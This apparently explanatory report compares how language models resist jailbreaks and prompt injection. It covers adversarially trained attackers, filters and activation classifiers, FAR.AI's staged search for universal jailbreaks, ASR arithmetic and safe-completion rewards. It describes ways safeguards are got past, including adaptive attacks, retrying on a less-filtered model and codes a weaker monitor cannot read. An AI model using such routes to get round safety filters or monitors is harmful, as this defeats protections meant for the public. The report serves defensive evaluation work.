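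2. GPT-Red writes attacks against a group of defending models.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its task.
4. Both sides keep learning, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks as the defenders improve.
5. OpenAI uses the finished attacker to generate training examples for the models it sells.

Without the reward for completing the task, defenders could win by refusing everything. OpenAI also tested the resulting models for over-refusal and reports no loss of ordinary ability.

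An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override a developer's instructions, succeed on Sol only 0.05% of the time. That figure measures resistance to the attacker that OpenAI used in training. A different trained attacker succeeded in 18% to 19% of its attempts in the *Climbing the Hill* tests of reasoning effort, but those tests used indirect attacks on a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

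The benefit extended to OpenAI's cheaper models. In one prompt injection test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.897 out of 1, well above the 0.697 scored by the earlier flagship, GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 and Terra 0.946.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks without its full set of production safeguards, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking. Yet the same release brought a large gain against prompt injection. A general increase in capability or better reasoning should have helped with both, so this is good evidence that robustness depends on which attacks a developer trains against.

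Training can also produce high scores without a filter. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resistance to three kinds of published jailbreak. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, scored 99.5, ahead of Claude 4.5 (98.5), GPT-5 (90.2) and Gemini 3 (70.4). The largest differences came from an adaptive attack, on which Qwen3.5 27B scored 99 and GPT-5 scored 75. However, developers can train against published attacks, and these scores don't measure how often Qwen3.5 refuses harmless requests.

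### Filters that only some models have

A filter can block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. If filters explain why one model resists jailbreaks better than another, the gap between the two models should be largest in the subjects the filters cover and should shrink when testers turn the filters off.

OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, but adapts the safeguards to each model. Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal state as it writes and can interrupt an unsafe answer. OpenAI does not list Luna among the models with these classifiers. Luna still has a two-stage filter, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model decides whether to block the reply.

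The stricter filters also block some harmless work, so OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model. This is a reasonable compromise if the weaker model can do less damage. However, an attack could then fail on Sol and succeed on Luna even if both models were equally likely to comply with it.

Anthropic seems to have followed a similar pattern. It introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and later extended them to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but apparently not to Haiku 4.5. Safeguards can also change after a model's release. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, after a fix was in place, so test results for Fable 5 may differ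 before and after that date.

A model's protection can vary greatly by subject. Davies describes a model on which the red team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Size and generation can't explain a gap within a single model, but a biology filter or safety training that concentrated on biology could.

Filters can also be less capable than the models they protect. AISI notes that an attacker and a capable model may be able to communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, so top-tier models may need filters that are more capable as well as stricter.

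### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is the clearest public comparison of the protection around different companies' flagship models. Timm and colleagues broke jailbreaks down into 67 components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 static attacks. They generated 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

The team tested these attacks on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three stages, separately for each model and subject:

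| Stage | Harmful requests per subject | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | Full set of 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak. The early stages should wrongly reject few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
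|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | More than $14,000 | More than $14,000 |

The cost is an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. In simplified form:

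expected cost = cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

At the rates in the table, an attacker would need to test about 16 random attacks on Grok or 56 on Gemini to find one that works. The share of attacks that work on Fable 5 and Sol may be zero, in which case no amount of money would be enough. But finding none in 1,000 attacks is also compatible with a share of up to about 0.3%, or roughly one in 330. The $14,000 minimum is based on a statistical limit of this kind, with a correction for attacks that largely duplicate each other.

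*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. They also depend on how much each test costs to run, so the number of universal jailbreaks is a more direct measure of robustness.

A reply counted as a successful attack only if three automated judges agreed that it was compliant, relevant and sufficiently harmful. Against human labels on 600 replies, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors fell evenly across all attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured score of 75%. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol therefore don't rule out attacks that work on half of requests or more.

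Reasoning settings are unlikely to explain the split. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest reasoning level, while Fable 5 and Sol withstood the attacks at medium in the first stage. A recent improvement between generations is also unlikely to explain it, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 withstood the attacks too.

Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects. A general improvement in the model would probably have helped in those subjects too, so a biology filter or targeted training is a more likely explanation.

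FAR.AI tested all the models through their companies' own services, so it is hard to tell whether filters or trained refusal blocked an attack. Filters probably account for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness, given how often it failed without them. Running the same attacks on Mythos would show how much Fable 5 depends on its safeguards.

The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which remain effective. For example, AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and Franco (2026) used automated attacks to get 702 harmful replies from Fable 5, though across a much wider range of subjects.

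### Refusals by the interface and by the model

A harmful request can fail because a company's interface blocks it or because the model writes a refusal. Artificial Analysis separates these cases in its Safety Index. The distinction matters because two products can have the same ASR for different reasons. If b is the share of attacks that the interface blocks, m is the share of the remainder that the model refuses, and all other replies are harmful, then

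ASR = (1 − b) × (1 − m)

Suppose one product has no filter and its model refuses 95% of attacks. Another product has a filter that blocks 80% of attacks, and its model refuses 75% of the rest. Both have an ASR of 5%. If an attacker bypassed the second product's filter and the model kept refusing at the same rate, its ASR would rise to 25%.

A model's refusal rate might change if its filter were removed. An input filter tends to remove the most obvious attacks, which the model would probably have refused anyway, so the measured refusal rate makes the model look weaker than it is. An output filter makes the model look stronger than it is, because it catches requests that the model had already begun to answer. Trained refusal is best measured by running the model without filters, which usually only the developer can do for a proprietary model.

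### A changed balance between refusing and answering

A developer can also change how readily a model answers without changing much else. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for approved security work. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race*, OpenAI trained it to be more permissive but did not intend it to be much more capable. It would probably have a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 on an ordinary jailbreak test, even though it would be behaving as intended.

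OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, changed the balance between refusing and answering for ordinary users. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company moved away from flat refusals. In the paper's example, o3 was asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two ways. It answered the neutral version in full but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to assess whether its own answer would be dangerous.

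The method builds on deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and another for safety (s), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A reply can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful and safe alternative. These invented scores show how the reward works for a request that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose:

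| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Safe-completion training strongly discourages giving dangerous instructions, but it can also reward a small policy breach more than a fully safe answer. If OpenAI's real scores sometimes follow this pattern, the training would produce fewer severe failures and more mild ones.

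Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They collected four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably mild. Across the whole test, its unsafe replies were less severe than those of the version trained to refuse.

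Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. The reviewed replies were to ordinary user prompts rather than jailbreak attempts, so the results show how safe completions change a model's answers but not how well they withstand a determined attacker.

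A model that answers more can have a higher ASR without being easier to persuade. Suppose an older model refuses 90 of 100 attacks and gives dangerous instructions to the other ten. Its successor gives dangerous instructions five times but also writes 80 partial answers, eight of which a judge considers mildly harmful. The ASR rises from 10% to 13%, although attackers get dangerous instructions half as often. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 looked much like this.

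The choice of judge can reduce this problem. FAR.AI's judges looked for specific harmful content and ignored the harmless parts of a reply, so GPT-5.6 Sol did not lose points for giving safe partial answers.

If a test includes harmless requests, a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, can separate a model's caution from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

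d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 3.3, and so does one that refuses 95% and 4.5%. The two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, but the second is more willing to answer, so it complies with harmful requests two and a half times as often (5% versus 2%).

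In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (82.9% versus 66.2%), but also more of the harmless ones (4.7% versus 1%). These figures give similar d′ values, about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol, so greater caution alone could explain the difference. It probably can't explain the much larger gain in OpenAI's fixed-prompt test, where the attack success rate for high-risk biology fell from 94.2% to 2.7%. The same increase in caution would have lowered that rate only to about 82%.

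Willingness to answer also explains part of Fable 5.1's higher attack success rate, because Fable 5.1 replied to more attacks than Fable 5. However, the additional replies can't explain most of the rise in successful persuasion.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Reasoning complicates all these comparisons. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers users, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, so the scores don't measure how much more robust a model becomes with additional reasoning. Filters that read a model's reasoning can also make reasoning appear to affect the model's own robustness, as probably happened with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

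The table lists what each explanation predicts about the gap between two variants when one has a lower ASR than the other. "Safety training" here means training that makes a model better at resisting attacks, not just more cautious.

| Test | If safety training explains the gap | If filters explain it | If willingness to answer explains it | If reasoning explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off all filters | Gap remains | Gap mostly disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
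| Compare different subjects | Largest where the developer trained most | Largest in subjects the filters cover | Largest where the developer changed its policy | Present in most subjects |
| Count only severe harm | Gap remains | Gap remains in covered subjects | Gap shrinks if the extra answers are mild | Gap remains |
| Add similar harmless requests | Few extra refusals | Extra blocks in covered subjects | The more robust variant also refuses more harmless requests | Few extra refusals if reasoning improves judgement |
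| Give both variants the same reasoning setting, with filters off | Gap remains | No gap at any setting | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or disappears |
| Develop new attacks separately on each variant | Gap shrinks if training covered only known attacks | Gap shrinks if the attacks get past the filters | Gap in mild answers remains | Gap shrinks if the attacks exploit the reasoning |
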